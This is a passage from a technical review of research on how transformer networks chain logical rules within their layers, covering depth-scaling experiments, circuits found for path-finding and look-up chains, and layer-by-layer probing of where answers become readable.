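Merrill and Sabharwal found a similar pattern on a task whose input is a sequence of rearrangements of five objects. At each position, the model must give the combined effect of all the rearrangements so far. They trained networks with 6 to 24 layers and measured the longest sequence on which the best run of each size stayed at least 95% accurate. Doubling this length took about 4.8 more layers, compared with 4 in their theoretical construction. Width helped far less, and doubling it in six-layer networks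 added only about seven rearrangements to the length. In small networks trained by He and colleagues on the same kind of task, the length at which accuracy collapsed also grew with the number of layers.

In all three experiments, each step depends on a single previous result, so the networks never have to merge rules with several conditions.

### Two, four and eight layers

Vompa and Tammet varied the number of conditions per rule directly. They trained networks with two, four and eight layers on rule-first problems up to depth 6, with one to three conditions per rule, using matched pairs, full visibility and joint training. The table gives the percentage of correct direct answers for networks of their standard width, averaged over three runs. The last column is for label-first problems with one to three conditions per rule.

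| Depth | Layers | One condition | Two conditions | Three conditions | Label-first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 84 | 70 | 60 | 54 |
| 5 | 4 | 92 | 80 | 65 | 58 |
| 5 | 8 | 98 | 97 | 90 | 69 |
| 6 | 2 | 85 | 68 | 59 | 53 |
| 6 | 4 | 92 | 77 | 60 | 57 |
| 6 | 8 | 95 | 93 | 81 | 62 |

Four layers can't complete six rounds of forward-chaining, yet the four-layer network solves 92% of depth-6 problems when each rule has one condition and 60% when each has three. This gap is expected if the network merges rules, because merging takes little computation with one condition and far more with three. Accuracy also drops much more with depth on three-condition rules, by about 29 points between depths 2 and 6, compared with about 4 points on one-condition rules.

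The effect of width gives some further support to the idea that networks with fewer layers merge rules. Vompa and Tammet expected merging to require a wider network, because the network has to keep track of more conditions at once. Widening the network led to statistically significant gains only with four layers. It made little difference with eight, which are enough for forward-chaining at these depths.

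Two layers can reach depth 3 at most, even with merging, but the two-layer network still gets 85% of one-condition problems right at depth 6. Its accuracy is almost the same at every depth from 2 to 6, so following the chain can't explain its score. It probably uses statistical hints that the matched pairs didn't remove, and the same hints may account for part of the four-layer network's 92%. On label-first problems, where those hints are less useful, the four-layer network does only slightly better than guessing.

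### From 8 to 128 layers

Vompa and Tammet then tried networks with up to 128 layers, using the same three training aids. Training the largest network took about two weeks, compared with 12 hours for the eight-layer one. They still trained the networks only on rule-first problems up to depth 6. The next table shows the networks' accuracy on label-first problems with up to 30 attributes.

| Layers | Direct, depth 0–6 | Written, depth 0–6 | Direct, depth 7–12 | Written, depth 7–12 |
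|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 85.7 | 97.4 | 62.7 | 87.1 |
| 16 | 96.6 | 98.7 | 60.3 | 83.5 |
| 32 | 99.6 | 99.8 | 72.0 | 92.3 |
| 64 | 99.9 | 100 | 81.8 | 98.3 |
| 96 | 99.8 | 99.9 | 77.8 | 96.0 |
| 128 | 100 | 99.9 | 93.2 | 98.3 |

Up to depth 6, direct answers catch up with written reasoning given enough layers. By a strict criterion, this takes 48 layers on label-first problems and 16 on rule-first ones. The criterion requires direct answers to be within one point of written ones at every depth, both in that network and in all larger ones.

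At depths 7 to 12, direct answers meet this criterion only on rule-first problems with up to 60 attributes, where they need 128 layers. This is partly because written reasoning does badly on those problems, with an accuracy of 81.0% compared with 88.9% for direct answers.

The 128-layer network doesn't match written reasoning, but it answers 93.2% of the deeper label-first problems correctly, over 30 points more than the eight-layer one. Neither was trained on problems deeper than 6, so much of the eight-layer network's apparent failure to generalize goes away with more layers. The 96-layer network does worse than the 64-layer one, however, so the exact figures may depend on chance in individual training runs.

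It is hard to explain why the trained networks needed so many layers. A hand-built network needs eight layers for depth 6 and fourteen for depth 12, while the trained ones needed 48 to match written reasoning on label-first problems at depth 6. Vompa and Tammet ask why training required "essentially an exponential number of layers" when forward-chaining needs only a linear number. All the trained networks had the same training depth limit, so the results are better evidence that they needed many extra layers than that the number grows exponentially with depth.

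Rule composition doesn't fully explain the excess either. It could explain why the networks need a lot of computation, but not why that computation has to be spread over many layers, since extra width should also help. Increasing the number of attention heads from four to sixteen raised the eight-layer network's accuracy on label-first problems up to depth 6 from 85.7% to 90.6%, while doubling the layers raised it to 96.6%. Composition also skips intermediate facts, since merging A→B and B→C into A→C never proves B, but probes of the larger networks show intermediate facts marked as proved. Vompa and Tammet suspect the networks use a mixture of the two methods.

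Training the eight-layer network four times as long brought it only to 87.2%, so longer training does not close the gap. The lack of MLPs may explain part of it. The hand-built BERT uses its MLPs to check that all of a rule's conditions hold, and these networks have only attention layers. But in a separate comparison with eight layers, adding MLPs raised average accuracy from 85.2% to 89.1%, which is far from closing the gap. Vompa and Tammet also suggest that spare layers help the network separate facts that overlap within the same hidden state.

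### Solutions that training doesn't find

The BERT that Zhang and colleagues trained has the same architecture as the hand-built one, but it scored only 57.3% on label-first problems at depth 6. It had more than enough layers, and the hand-built BERT uses only a small fraction of the available weights.

Richard (2024), in *Depth Extrapolation of Decoders Trained on Nested Structures*, shows the same contrast on a simpler task, completing sequences of nested parentheses. He derived a formula for the weights of a model that fits a single training sequence perfectly, and proved that this model also completes any other sequence correctly, however deeply nested. Transformers trained by gradient descent did not reach such a solution. They needed many examples and a wide network to do well on sequences nearly as deep as those in training, and they failed as the difference in depth grew.

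Closing parentheses doesn't involve applying rules, so the result carries over to proofs only by analogy. *Nested Depth Generalization in Transformers* studies nested expressions in propositional logic, which are closer to proofs. It reports that large models trained from scratch on many examples do slightly better than expected beyond their training depth, but don't find compact solutions that would solve the task perfectly. Calling the model repeatedly to work through each expression piece by piece helped much more, but still left errors.

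The training signal seems to matter as much as the number of layers. In the rearrangement experiment, the networks had to give the right result at every position, so they got feedback on each intermediate step. The k-hop networks were trained on short chains as well as long ones. A network trained only on true-or-false labels gets no such guidance, and Vompa and Tammet tested the effect of removing it. The table compares direct answers with and without joint training on label-first problems up to depth 6. In joint training, the network also learns to write out the steps.

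| Layers | Without joint training | With joint training |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 65.6 | 85.7 |
| 16 | 53.9 | 96.6 |
| 32 | 61.6 | 99.6 |

Without joint training, the larger networks do worse than the eight-layer one. The 16-layer network doesn't learn the rule-first problems it trained on, scoring 52.3%. Extra layers allow a network to carry out a longer proof, but in these experiments the networks learned to use them only when training also included the steps.

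## Circuits found in transformers that chain rules

Researchers look inside small transformers for *circuits*, the particular attention heads and layers that together turn an input into an answer. Finding a circuit shows what the layers of a trained network do, which accuracy figures can't show. Researchers can then predict what the circuit would do with a longer chain of rules.

### Climbing a tree one level per layer

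Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, trained a six-layer transformer to find paths in trees. Each tree has 16 numbered nodes and 15 edges, and no node has more than two children. The input lists the edges in random order, then names a goal and the root. The model must write the path from the root to the goal. An edge such as 4→8 works like a rule with one condition.

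Branches make the task difficult. Suppose the root is 4, the goal is 9, and the edges include 4→8, 4→13, 8→2, 8→11, 2→5 and 5→9. The first step is either 8 or 13, and the edges near the root don't show which one leads to 9. The model has to choose the right one in a single forward pass, as it would for a direct answer.

It does this by starting from the goal. The first layer copies the upper node of each edge into the hidden state of the lower node, and copies the goal into the hidden state of the last token. The later layers then climb:

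| Layer | Node added to the last token's hidden state |
|---|---|
| 1 | 9 (the goal) |
| 2 | 5 |
| 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 8 |

Since 8 is a child of the root, the model writes 8. Brinkmann and colleagues call the attention heads that do the climbing *deduction heads*. The first layer prepares the edges, leaving five layers for climbing, so the model can climb at most five edges in one pass.

Probes support part of this account. After the first layer, but not before it, a linear probe can recover each edge perfectly from the hidden state of its lower node. The researchers used *causal scrubbing* to test whether the model uses the nodes it finds. In their account, the output of layer 3's head matters only for identifying node 2. If that is right, the answer should stay the same when this output is replaced with the same head's output from a different tree that also has node 2 two edges above its goal.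 Swaps of this kind preserved close to 100% of the model's performance on paths of up to five edges.

A replication, *Deductive Logic in Language Models*, found the same mechanism after correcting a flaw in the original tree generator. The paper reports that, away from the main path, the generator always gave a child a larger number than its parent. The researchers removed this hint and trained the same design to 99.9% accuracy.

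### Paths longer than the layers allow

The original model wrote the whole path correctly for 99.7% of 15,000 new trees, some of which need more than five steps. When a tree needs more than five, the model climbs from several nodes at once. It uses tokens whose content it no longer needs, such as commas, as working memory. Each of these *register tokens* stores a partial path that starts from a different node, and the last two layers join the partial paths. For example, if the last token has climbed from the goal to node B, and a register token has climbed from B to A, joining them extends the last token's path to A.

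Brinkmann and colleagues tested whether the model uses the paths stored in its register tokens by replacing those tokens' hidden states after layer 4 with those from another tree. This had no effect on paths of up to four edges, very little effect at five, and a clear effect on longer paths. But the model's predictions didn't depend entirely on the stored paths. The last two layers also raise the scores of the current node's children if those children have children of their own. This one-step heuristic avoids some dead ends but doesn't find the goal.

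The guess works especially well on long paths because, in a small tree, a long path leaves few nodes for other branches. A path of 15 edges uses all 16 nodes, so no node has more than one child and the model never has to choose between branches. High accuracy on the longest paths is therefore weak evidence that the model carries out many steps of inference.

In a larger tree with long side branches, looking one step ahead would help much less, and two joining layers could extend the path only a limited distance. Brinkmann and colleagues didn't test larger trees, but they conclude that the model's deductive reasoning works only up to a certain depth. How exactly the layers join partial paths is still unclear.

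### Merging sets of reachable nodes

In a tree, climbing from the goal is easy because each node has only one parent. *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (Saparov, Pawar and colleagues, 2024) used directed graphs without cycles, where several edges can lead into the same node. Given a start and a goal, the model has to name the next node on a path between them. This is equivalent to finding the next step of a proof with one-condition rules. If Alice is a mammal and the model has to prove that she can shiver, the next step might be "Alice is warm-blooded".

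Saparov and colleagues measured difficulty by *lookahead*, the number of steps the model must search from the start to find the goal. In plain random graphs, the lookahead is usually one or two, and large values are exponentially rare, so they also built *balanced* graphs, in which every lookahead is equally common and simple heuristics don't work. They trained six-layer transformers with one attention head per layer on 883 million examples, with up to 41 nodes per graph. The table gives percent accuracy on balanced graphs at different lookaheads.

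| Training graphs | 4 | 5 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 | 16 | 17 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain random | 93 | 26 | 40 | 43 | 51 | 52 | 50 | 52 | 49 |
| Balanced, lookahead up to 12 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 99 | 96 | 84 | 67 | 53 | 49 |

A third model, trained on balanced graphs with lookaheads up to 20, scored at least 96% at every lookahead. Six layers are therefore enough for 20 steps, so the drop in the second row comes from what that row's model learned.

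To find the circuit, the researchers changed attention weights one at a time, setting each to zero or to a large value, and noted which changes affected the answer. They repeated this for earlier layers to find the operations that the later ones depended on. Then they altered the input, for example by renaming a node, to see what information each important operation used. They linked these operations into a graph of the whole computation for one example.

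The graphs show that the network searches from every node at once. The hidden state for each node records the set of nodes reachable from it (or the set that can reach it), and each layer merges these sets. If node 1's set of reachable nodes includes node 3, and node 3's includes node 5, the next layer can add node 5 to node 1's set. In theory, the sets can double in size at each layer, so six layers could cover 64 nodes. In the model trained on lookaheads up to 20, Saparov and colleagues found an unbroken series of merges for every node on the path in 92% to 99% of examples, compared with at most 5% in an untrained network.

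The model trained to lookahead 12 fails a few steps beyond that, and Saparov and colleagues point out that many of its merges don't combine the largest sets available. Four doublings are enough to cover 16 nodes, so training to lookahead 12 doesn't force a six-layer network to merge efficiently. Inefficient merging is a plausible but incomplete explanation for the failure, because the model trained to lookahead 20 also makes many inefficient merges and still answers correctly. At the greatest lookaheads tested, the method still found a full series of merges in over 80% of examples, although the weaker model's accuracy was only about 50%. Evidently, information about every node on the path can reach the output without leading to the right answer.

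Learning also becomes harder as graphs grow. The researchers trained eight-layer networks from 14 random starting points for each graph size, and the share that learned the task fell towards zero as the maximum size rose. On graphs of up to 31 nodes, increasing the number of parameters from 0.9 million to 60.4 million didn't consistently reduce the training needed. Letting the model search in written steps made the task easier, but larger graphs were still difficult.

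### Training graphs that match the network's reach

Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, found a more exact limit for networks that read a whole undirected graph and predict, for every pair of nodes, whether a path connects them. Each layer can at most triple the distance over which the network detects connections. If every node has a record of all nodes within m steps, two nodes up to 2m steps apart have a recorded node in common. Attention can match them on that node and copy one's record into the other's. The copied record includes nodes up to m steps further away, so the combined record can reach 3m steps.

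A network with L layers can thus cover a distance of 3ᴸ. The researchers proved that this limit is exact for a simplified transformer whose weights are never negative. Even without that restriction, trained two-layer networks were reliable up to nine steps and three-layer networks up to 27. A standard two-layer transformer also reached nine. With a causal mask, the order of the rules matters too. *Limit Analysis for Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning Tasks with Information Propagation Rules* (Tian, Chen and colleagues, 2025) analyses matching rules under which a three-layer network can follow three steps in the least favourable order and at most four in the most favourable.

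Whether a network learns to merge depends on its training graphs. Ye and colleagues split the weights of their simplified network into a part that follows edges and a part that counts how many edges each node has. Counting edges is a shortcut that works because nodes with many edges are usually connected in random graphs. Training strengthens this shortcut when the examples include connected nodes that are too far apart for the network to link by following edges.

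The researchers tested this with a standard two-layer transformer on graphs made of two separate ten-node chains, where connected nodes are at most nine steps apart. The model got almost none of these graphs completely right after training on ordinary random graphs, but it generalized to them when trained only on graphs within its nine-step limit.

Training on distances that are too short also causes failures. A one-layer network can cover three steps, but when Ye and colleagues trained one on graphs with distances of at most two, it solved the shorter test chains and failed on the longer ones. As with unseen proof depths, the network has enough layers for the extra step but doesn't learn to use them fully.

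### Modus ponens on its own

*A Study of Modus Ponens in Transformer Models* (Pirozelli and Cozman, 2025) uses only the basic inference "p is true, and p implies q, so q is true". Each problem is a string of letters with a starting fact, a shuffled list of rules and a final fact. The rule "cf" means that c implies f. At level 2, the label is True if two rules follow in a row from the starting fact, and False if the chain breaks after one. The same holds working backwards from the final fact.

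Transformers trained from scratch solved level 2 easily, and even a single layer with 48 attention heads was enough. At level 3, the models reached almost perfect accuracy on the training problems but failed on new problems at the same level, even after up to 10,000 passes through the data. Pirozelli and Cozman didn't test the successful level-2 models on longer chains.

One proposed explanation is that the models match patterns instead of applying rules one after another. Attention heads would detect particular rules, such as "c implies f", and the feed-forward network would recognize which combinations form a valid chain. At level 2, the network would need to recognize at least 26 × 650 × 25 = 422,500 combinations of a starting letter, a first rule and the condition of a second. A third step would multiply this by 649, giving about 274 million. Running such a circuit for longer wouldn't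 let it solve longer chains, because each extra step creates new combinations to memorize.

The evidence for this account is indirect. It comes from attention maps, which vary between models and are hard to interpret, from ablations of the network's components, and from the failure at level 3. The researchers also removed the letter p from the training data and tested models on problems containing it. The best models scored up to 93%, but this does not show that they had learned a rule that works for any letter. Each letter has only one place in the original chain, and the label can be worked out from either end, so a model can often ignore p and use the other end.

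### A separate head for each look-up

Circuits in deeper networks show how closely each step can be tied to one layer. Muşat (2024), in *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers*, trained transformers to follow chains of look-ups, such as from A to B and from B to C. One network had 24 layers, each with a single attention head, and learned chains of four look-ups. Its circuit developed in stages:

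| Order of appearance | Layers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 and 21 | B |
| 2 | 22 | C |
| 3 | 23 | D |
| 4 | 24 | E |

Each later head reused the earlier ones. Removing the attention paths outside the circuit raised the network's average squared error only from 0.031 to 0.045, so the circuit accounts for most of the network's behavior. In three smaller networks that learned chains of three look-ups, Muşat found different arrangements, none of which used the minimum number of heads.

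These networks learned the task only when the training targets included every intermediate result. When Muşat trained 64 networks to give only the final result of a three-step chain, all of them failed, whether they had one layer or eight. This is consistent with Vompa and Tammet's experiments, in which joint training helped.

Other networks also divide the work between fixed layers. In *Deductive Logic in Language Models*, a two-layer network writes out chains of up to five rules. Its first layer copies letters to neighbouring positions, and its second finds the rule that starts with the required letter. Each written token starts a new pass, so the same two layers carry out every step. They could in principle repeat this indefinitely, but the network learned a fixed set of positions and always writes five slots, so a sixth rule would fall outside its training. In *A Implies B* (2024), a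 three-layer network answers questions about either a simple chain or one with a logical operator. For the simple chain, the second layer already has the answer, and the third only passes it on.

### The circuits compared

| Source | Work per layer | Greatest reach found | Causal evidence | Chains longer than in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brinkmann and colleagues | Climbs one edge | Five edges, more by joining paths | Strong up to five edges, partial beyond | Not tested |
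| Saparov and colleagues | Merges sets of nodes | At least 20 steps with six layers | Altered attention weights and inputs | Trained to 12: 96% at 14, 53% at 17 |
| Ye and colleagues | Up to triples the distance | 9 steps with two layers, 27 with three | None from interventions, but the weights match the theory | A one-layer network trained to distance 2 fails on longer chains |
| Pirozelli and Cozman | Detects particular rules (suggested) | Two steps | Ablation of network components | Not tested |
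| Muşat | One look-up in each of the last four layers | Four look-ups | Removal of other attention paths | Not tested |
| *Deductive Logic* (written steps) | Copies, then finds a rule | Five rules | None | Not tested |

All of these tasks use rules with a single condition. *Deductive Logic* lists six earlier circuit studies, and five of them cover no more than two steps. Direct evidence of how a circuit handles long chains is therefore limited, and the table includes none for chains of rules with several conditions.

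### Why correct steps still run out

Suppose layers 2, 3 and 4 of a network each always apply one rule correctly, and training never required a fourth step. On a depth-4 query, layer 4 derives the third fact in the chain, but layer 5 has separate weights and may not have learned to apply the next rule. The third fact can't go back to layer 2 either, because information only moves forward through the layers. If layer 5 hasn't learned to continue, the network stops one step short even though every step it took was correct.

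A circuit tied to particular layers should work well up to a certain proof depth and then fail abruptly, unless the network has some other way to guess the answer. Errors in a written proof build up gradually instead.

Adding layers before training raises the number of look-ups a transformer could chain, but the number it actually chains depends on what those layers learn. Many layers in Muşat's 24-layer network do no useful work, yet the network performs its fourth look-up in the last layer, so a fifth would have to come after layer 24. The unused layers near the start can't help unless further training moves the whole circuit earlier.

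Circuits that merge partial results can chain more steps, but they also have a limit. That limit doesn't have to match the maximum training depth exactly, because one merge can cover several steps. This could explain why the model trained on lookaheads up to 12 still did well at 14. It might also help explain how a RuleTaker model trained up to depth 3 solved depth-5 questions, although that model's circuit is unknown.

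Experiments on large language models offer some support for the idea that a step has to happen in the right layer. The survey *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes work by Biran and colleagues on questions that require two remembered facts. Many wrong answers arose because the model found the first fact too late for the remaining layers to use it. Copying a hidden state from a later layer back into an earlier one and rerunning the layers after it corrected some of these errors, by giving the model another chance to use layers it had already passed.

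The argument applies only to circuits that tie their steps to particular layers, and not all do. *Spectral Journey* (2025) describes a transformer that finds shortest paths by comparing distances between learned vectors for the edges, not by taking one step per layer. The 128-layer network that Vompa and Tammet trained on problems up to depth 6 may be another exception. It solved most problems at depths 7 to 12, so some of its layers may have learned to continue past the sixth step, or it may merge rules. Vompa and Tammet studied what its hidden states represent, but they didn't extract a circuit that could show how it solves the deeper problems.

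## What probes show, layer by layer, as proofs get deeper

Extracting a circuit takes a lot of work, and nobody has done it for the 128-layer network. Probing takes less work and can be used on a network of any size. If a network does one proof step per layer, the answers to deeper queries should become readable at later layers. If it merges rules, each doubling of the proof's depth should delay the answer by only about one layer.

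### The saturation layer

Let A(ℓ, δ) be a probe's accuracy after layer ℓ on problems of depth δ, and let M(δ) be its highest accuracy after any layer. The saturation layer is

s(δ) = the smallest ℓ for which A(ℓ′, δ) ≥ M(δ) − ε at every layer ℓ′ ≥ ℓ,

where ε is a small margin, such as two percentage points. Suppose a probe for depth-3 queries scores 51, 64, 88, 96, 97, 97, 98 and 97% after layers 1 to 8. The maximum is 98%, so with a two-point margin the saturation layer is 4.

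An early saturation layer can also occur when the probe fails completely. If the probe's accuracy is about 50% after every layer, it is within the margin of its maximum from the first layer, so s(δ) is 1. For this reason, s(δ) is hard to interpret without M(δ).

*Inside the Loop* (2026), a study of looped transformers that follow chains of look-ups, uses a related measure called the *onset*. For each step of the chain, the onset is the first layer where a probe's accuracy is at least 0.5 higher than that of a control probe trained on shuffled labels. It marks where a fact first becomes readable, rather than where it stops becoming more readable, as the saturation layer does.

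### What a probe can look for

Three kinds of information would help to show how a network handles a proof. For the query "Nora is big", they are:

- **The final answer:** whether "Nora is big" is provable.
- **Intermediate conclusions:** whether "Nora is rough", "Nora is kind" and "Nora is smart" are provable, with a separate reading for each.
- **Steps completed:** how many rounds of the proof the network has finished so far.

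The final answer is the easiest to test for, but finding it with a probe doesn't show whether the model proved it or made a well-informed guess. Intermediate conclusions reveal more. Pan and colleagues describe work on questions that require two remembered facts. The linking fact appeared in the hidden states when a model combined the two, but not on questions it could answer through a direct association. However, a network that merges rules could also skip intermediate conclusions, so their absence doesn't prove that it guessed.

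Probing for the number of completed steps would answer the question most directly, but no one seems to have published such a probe for rule-based proofs solved in a single pass. The nearest example is *Real-Time Progress Prediction in Reasoning Language Models* (2025), which trained linear probes to predict how far through a piece of written reasoning a given token lies. The hidden states contained this information, though the signal was weaker in longer texts. However, these probes predicted position in a text rather than the number of rules applied.

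### Three predictions for a twelve-step proof

Suppose an eight-layer network has learned to solve chains of one-condition rules up to depth 6 and now gets a query of depth 12. The table shows how many steps of the chain it would have covered after each layer under three simple accounts. The numbers are calculated for illustration, not taken from an experiment.

| After layer | One step per layer | Doubling | Learned schedule |
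|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 7 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 12 (proved) | 4 |
| 6 | 6 | 12 | 6 |
| 8 | 8 | 12 | 6 |

A network that takes one step per layer would need twelve layers, so it fails here, although it would solve queries of depth 7 and 8. A network that merges rules as well as applying them can reach depth 2ᴸ − 1 after L layers, so four layers could be enough. A network that follows a learned schedule has learned to take six particular steps in six particular layers. It stops after the sixth step, leaving two layers unused, so it fails even at depth 7.

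A model that performs one step per layer and a model that follows a learned schedule both fail at depth 12, so accuracy there can't distinguish them. Probes for intermediate conclusions could, because eight conclusions would be readable after the last layer in the first model and six in the second. Real networks may well fit neither pattern. They could use several layers for each step, or merge some rules and apply others one at a time.

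### Reading every layer through the network's own output

Vompa and Tammet developed a way to read provability from any layer without training a classifier for each. At the end of a normal pass, their network compares the last hidden state with two learned vectors, one for "provable" and one for "unprovable", and turns the results into probabilities. The same comparison works badly on earlier layers because each layer rotates the hidden states, so a direction that represents "provable" after layer 8 may have no particular meaning after layer 3.

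To correct for this, they rotate the earlier states back into line. Let H_ℓ hold the hidden states after layer ℓ for a sample of training problems, with one row per token, and let H_L hold those after the final layer. They find the rotation R_ℓ that minimizes

‖H_ℓ R_ℓ − H_L‖,

the overall distance between the rotated states and the final ones. This is known as Procrustes alignment. For a new problem, they rotate the hidden state after layer ℓ, apply the network's usual final rescaling, and compare the result with the two output vectors. That gives a confidence in the right answer after each layer.

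A rotation preserves lengths and angles, so it can't carry out any of the deduction. The method also uses no true-or-false labels, so it can't learn to solve the problems as a powerful classifier might. But it could still pick up statistical cues, such as a correlation between the number of rules in a problem and the final answer. The best rotation may then partly align the two, and the read-out would show some confidence before the network has proved anything.

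### Where the answer settles

Vompa and Tammet applied this read-out to the query's token in their eight-layer network trained with all three aids. They compared problems whose rules all have one condition with problems whose rules all have three. With one condition, the confidence settles at about layer ⌈log₂ δ⌉, as expected if the network merges rules. With three conditions, it settles only at about layer δ, which suggests forward-chaining. The table shows the layers these two formulas give.

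| Query depth | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One condition per rule | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Three conditions per rule | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |

The curves cover depths 0 to 6, and the network was trained on all of them. The formulas differ by only one layer at depths 2 and 3, so the contrast between them rests mainly on depths 4 to 6. The log₂ δ result is also based on the 25th percentile of confidence across problems, so about three quarters of the problems have settled by that layer, and the rest may take longer.

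The early answers could also come from hints that a network can compute in two layers, without merging any rules. Vompa and Tammet's two-layer network can't follow a chain of six rules, yet it solves far more depth-6 problems when each rule has one condition than when each has three. Such hints are evidently much more useful when rules have one condition. A network that used them would also settle on its answer early on one-condition problems and later on the others.

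Another of their experiments makes this explanation more plausible. They trained a network that applies a single layer eight times and tracked its confidence on depth-6 problems from both samplers. The answer settled before the sixth repetition on rule-first problems, like those it had trained on, but not until at least the sixth on label-first problems of the same depth.

Vompa and Tammet take the early answers as a sign of shortcuts and the late ones as a sign of forward-chaining. They also argue that merging should be especially feasible on label-first problems, where the main rules all lead from one level to the next, yet the answer comes late on those problems. So the same network can have different saturation layers for the same proof depth, depending on where the problems come from. An answer that settles early is weak evidence of merging unless the test also rules out hints.

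### Intermediate conclusions in larger networks

The same read-out works on every token of the problem, so it can also show which intermediate conclusions the network marks as provable. Vompa and Tammet checked these readings against a logic solver on label-first problems up to depth 6. They scored the readings with F1, which is high only if the read-out finds most provable statements and rarely marks others as provable. The score rose as they added layers to the network.

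This is the best evidence so far that larger networks compute the intermediate steps of a proof instead of predicting the answer directly. A more specific test would check whether each fact becomes readable only after the facts it depends on, as it should in forward-chaining.

Joint training is another possible explanation for why the network marks these facts, because marking "Nora is smart" as proved could help it write out the steps even if the direct answer never uses that fact. Vompa and Tammet did not alter these hidden states to see whether the direct answer changed, and they describe their conclusions about the network's method as interpretations.

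Smaller networks may contain the facts even when the F1 score is low, because the read-out finds a fact only if the network stores it in the same form as its final answer. A small network could store "Nora is smart" in another form that its later layers can use.

### RoBERTa on RuleTaker and SimpleLogic

Pirozelli and colleagues trained more conventional probes on RoBERTa-large, the 24-layer network used in the RuleTaker experiments. They fine-tuned one copy of the network on each of four logic datasets, including RuleTaker and SimpleLogic. They then froze each copy and trained a new classifier at each of 25 positions, one after the initial embedding and one after each layer. Each classifier saw only the hidden state of the first input token, from which the network normally produces its answer.

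On RuleTaker, accuracy in the lower and middle layers stayed close to 50%, the baseline for a network without fine-tuning, then rose quickly to about 99% in the final layers. Results on the other datasets were similar, except that accuracy on SimpleLogic also rose somewhat in the first layers. Pirozelli and colleagues suggest that a simple property such as the number of premises could explain this early rise, which fits what Zhang and colleagues found about that dataset.

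They did not split the results by proof depth, so their curves can't show whether deeper queries have later saturation layers. But accuracy near 50% in the middle layers means that even the answers to depth-0 questions hadn't yet reached the first token. About three in ten questions in Clark and colleagues' test set have depth 0. If the new sample has a similar mix, a probe that could read only those answers and guessed the rest would score about 66%.

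The late rise therefore probably reflects when the answer reaches the first token, not how long the proof takes. The network could have finished the proof much earlier at the tokens of the rules and the query. For the same reason, the curve only weakly supports Pirozelli and colleagues' interpretation that the upper layers hold features specific to each dataset instead of a general ability to reason. Finding the steps of a proof requires probing the tokens where those steps would happen, as in Vompa and Tammet's read-out.

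### Recovering proofs from attention

Attention weights show which sentences the network draws on. In *Towards a Mechanistic Interpretation of Multi-Step Reasoning Capabilities of Language Models*, Hou, Li and colleagues (2023) tried to recover ProofWriter proofs from the attention of LLaMA, a language model with 7 billion parameters and 32 layers. They tested it with four worked examples in its prompt and, separately, after fine-tuning. To simplify the data, they removed layers that the task didn't need, 13 in the prompted model and 18 in the fine-tuned one, and reduced the remaining attention weights to one number per sentence and layer.

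Their probe has two parts. One decides which sentences belong to the proof, and the other decides the height of each of those sentences in the proof tree, with the facts at height 0. Both parts classify a sentence by comparing its attention pattern with the most similar known examples. To check that the patterns come from learning, the researchers compared each F1 score with the score for a randomly initialized model:

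probe score = (F1 − F1 of the random model) / (1 − F1 of the random model).

A score of 0 means the trained model's attention is no more informative than the random one's, and 100% means the probe is always right. The table shows the scores for one-step proofs.

| Sentences in the theory | Accuracy, prompted | Proof sentences, prompted | Proof sentences, fine-tuned | Heights, prompted | Heights, fine-tuned |
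|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 95.1 | 44.8 | 48.1 | 93.3 | 96.2 |
| 8 | 92.2 | 27.4 | 40.1 | 83.8 | 96.4 |
| 16 | 89.6 | 17.2 | 21.1 | 77.9 | 89.3 |
| 24 | 86.1 | 9.4 | 17.3 | 80.3 | 94.4 |

The fine-tuned model answers all of these questions correctly, but when the input has 24 sentences, the probe can barely identify the relevant ones. The model must be using those sentences, so the information is present in a form the probe doesn't detect, perhaps because averaging over all the attention heads hides it. A low probe score is therefore poor evidence that a model lacks the information.

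The high scores for height also need caution. In a one-step proof, the sentence at height 1 is presumably the rule and the others are facts. A probe could therefore predict height correctly just because the model attends to rules and facts differently, whether or not it is working through a proof.

Hou and colleagues also ran the probe on the prompted model layer by layer. The score for finding proof sentences levelled off at layer 2, while the score for heights kept rising until the middle layers. They conclude that the model first selects the useful sentences and then works out the reasoning step. This order makes sense, but they kept only proofs of depth 0 and 1, about 70% of the dataset, to avoid ambiguous trees. These proofs involve at most one rule application, so the experiment can't show whether a second or third would take more layers.

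Across 2,048 random samples of questions, the prompted model's accuracy had a correlation of 0.71 with the height score and 0.27 with the other score. Larger theories lower both the accuracy and the scores, so part of the relationship may come from how many large theories each sample included. Hou and colleagues tested causation by removing selected attention heads, but only in GPT-2 on the task of finding the k-th smallest number in a list. Removing 10% of the heads that focused on particular ranks greatly reduced accuracy.

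### More steps, more layers?

Outside rule-based logic, *Do LLMs Really Think Step-by-step In Implicit Reasoning?* (2024) probed for the result of each step in multi-step calculations. In a model trained to calculate without writing its steps, the results became readable one after another across its layers. The second result began to emerge at layer 20 in three-step problems and at layer 23 in four-step problems. In five-step problems, the model began the early steps but ran out of layers before the fourth and fifth.

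This resembles a model working one step at a time and running out of layers. But the second step happened three layers later when the problem had one more step, whereas all three simple accounts predict the same layer whatever the problem's length. Longer problems therefore had fewer layers left after the second step and also needed more of them. A model without this special training showed hardly any trace of the intermediate results, even when it answered correctly.

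In *Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?*, Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) tested models on the family-relations task that Gontier and colleagues had used for written proofs. Each story gives a chain of 2 to 10 relations, and the model must complete a sentence such as "Therefore, Juan is Kenneth's" with one word. To follow the answer through the layers, Curth and colleagues applied the model's normal output step to the last token's hidden state after each layer. This method, called the *logit lens*, works like Vompa and Tammet's read-out without the rotation.

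In existing language models of up to 14 billion parameters, words for family relations became readable about two-thirds of the way through the network. In most of the smaller models, accuracy began to rise at the same layer for short and long stories. In some of the larger ones, including Llama-3.1-8B, it began to rise several layers earlier for short stories.

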